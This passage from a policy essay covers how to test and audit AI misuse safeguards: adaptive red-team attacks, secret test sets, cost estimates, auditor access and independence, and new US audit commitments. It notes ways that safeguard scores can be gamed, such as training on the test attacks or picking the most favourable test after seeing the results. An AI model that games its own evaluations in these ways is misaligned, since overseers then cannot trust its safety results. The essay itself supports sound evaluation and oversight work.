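Several figures are harder to game than one. Blocking everything raises the catch rate but also the false positive rate, and training on the test attacks does little to improve results against people who write new ones. A developer can still pick the most favourable test after seeing the scores, so it should write down its test plan before testing, as AMTSO's standard requires of antivirus testers. Independent testers can also keep some attacks secret and run them through ordinary accounts on the system customers use.

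These measures don't remove the problem, because secret attacks stop being secret once a developer finds them in its logs. Testers therefore have to keep replacing them, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. Maple and colleagues argue that the choice of attacks, prompts and graders needs its own oversight as benchmarks change, with records that let others reproduce the measurements or prove them wrong. As a compromise, testers can repeat a small fixed set of attacks every time for comparison and spend most of their effort on new ones.

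### What a small developer can afford

Most of the list is cheap for a developer that already runs tests. At an assumed 5 cents per attempt, the 2,000 original attempts and 2,000 variants in report A would cost $200, and the adaptive test, with at most 5,000 attempts, would cost up to $250. The experts would cost much more, at $30,000 if they worked 100 hours at an assumed $300 an hour. Having people label answers would be an additional cost.

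A small developer that can't pay for this can make a smaller claim. It could say that its filter blocked all 200 independent attempts with one named technique, which puts the miss rate for such attempts below about 1.5%. It could add that nobody has tested the filter against adaptive attackers. Customers could then decide whether they need more. The developer could also use shared tests, such as the MLCommons benchmark or the attacks behind FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, though these wouldn't test adaptive attacks either.

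Requirements should depend more on the possible harm than on the size of the company. A five-person company that offers a model able to help with biological weapons creates much the same danger as a large company with an equally capable model. A company that adds a chatbot to a shoe shop's website has far less to prove. If it uses a large developer's model, it can rely partly on that developer's report, as long as the report covers the same version and the shop hasn't switched off any safeguards.

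### Giving the details to auditors

Developers could publish the overall results and show the sensitive details only to auditors. An auditor could inspect the test attacks and any unpublished results, check a sample of the grader's decisions, and confirm that the tested version is the one customers get. Restricting access in this way would be reasonable for the attacks themselves, but it would not justify withholding harmless facts such as the sample size.

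The public also needs to know what the auditor concluded and how. Outsiders have only Anthropic's brief account of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5, so they can't tell which claim the verdict supports. An auditor should publish its own statement that includes the version it examined, the work it did, the access it lacked and any disagreement with the developer.

An outside auditor may also hesitate to criticize a client that can replace it. A regulator or an industry body could choose the auditor while the developer pays. Another possible remedy is to require a developer that dismisses its auditor to explain why and to let the auditor respond publicly. Security clearances and confidentiality agreements may be necessary for the most dangerous subjects, but they shouldn't prevent an auditor from saying that a safeguard failed.

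Outside auditing may soon become more common in the United States. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines are for carrying out voluntary commitments from September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

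How useful these audits are for judging safeguards will depend on what the auditors are required to examine. An audit of internal controls could confirm that a company tests every new classifier, keeps records and has a manager approve the results. The company in report B could pass such an audit if it followed its own procedures, even though attackers got harmful help in 60% of attempts. The auditors would have to attack the deployed system themselves, or check the results of someone who had, to find that problem.
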